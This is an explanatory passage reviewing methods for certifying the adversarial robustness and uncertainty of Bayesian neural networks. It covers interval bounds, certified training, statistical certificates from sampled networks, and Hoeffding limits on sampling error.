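The published version of *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane et al., 2025) replaced most of the 2023 experiments. With one hidden layer of 100 units on MNIST, ordinary training gave low bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$ even at $\epsilon=0.001$, while certified training gave useful bounds up to $\epsilon=0.1$. In experiments that varied network size, ordinarily trained networks with one hidden layer had bounds above 0.7 at every width at $\epsilon=0.001$, but deeper ones had much lower bounds. With certified training, the bounds stayed high at $\epsilon=0.03$ until the network had three wide layers.

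On chest X-rays, the bounds on the decision were useful at resolutions up to 128 by 128 pixels. On a three-class traffic-sign problem, a network with 96% accuracy had useful bounds up to $\epsilon=0.001$, about a quarter of one brightness step. This network is far more accurate than the 2023 network, but the certified change is about eight times smaller.

They also used upper bounds to certify uncertainty. If no class can exceed a chosen probability for any input close to an unfamiliar image, an attacker cannot force a confident answer there. This proves a version of the protection that Gal and Smith had assumed, but only around the images tested. They could not certify any uncertainty for the X-ray network at 224 by 224 pixels.

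*BNN-DP* (2023) is a method for tightening the bounds on decisions. Wicker and colleagues describe it as using dynamic programming to track the values inside the network instead of boxes of weights. It does not cover $P_{\text{safe}}$.

A statistical certificate can also avoid weight boxes. In 2019, Cardelli and others proposed estimating $P_{\text{safe}}$ by sampling networks and checking each one. If a verifier for ordinary networks certifies all 300 sampled networks, then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is above 0.977 with 99.9% confidence, however many weights the network has. Wicker and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with certainty, but randomised smoothing already relies on the same kind of statistical confidence.

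For a guarantee that does not depend on a particular attack, the check on each draw has to be a proof. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) follows the definitions of Cardelli and others on a breast-cancer dataset, but it checks each of 100 draws with FGSM, which can miss adversarial examples, so its figures can overstate robustness.

A certificate for the exact predictive mean also does not cover the sampling error of a real prediction. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (2026) controls that error with rules for when to stop drawing weights, but it does not cover altered inputs, so a deployed network needs both guarantees. If a certificate puts the true class's mean probability at 0.63 or more in a two-class problem, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of 100 independent draws gives the wrong answer to at most 3.4%. With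 400 draws, the limit falls to about 1 in 700,000.
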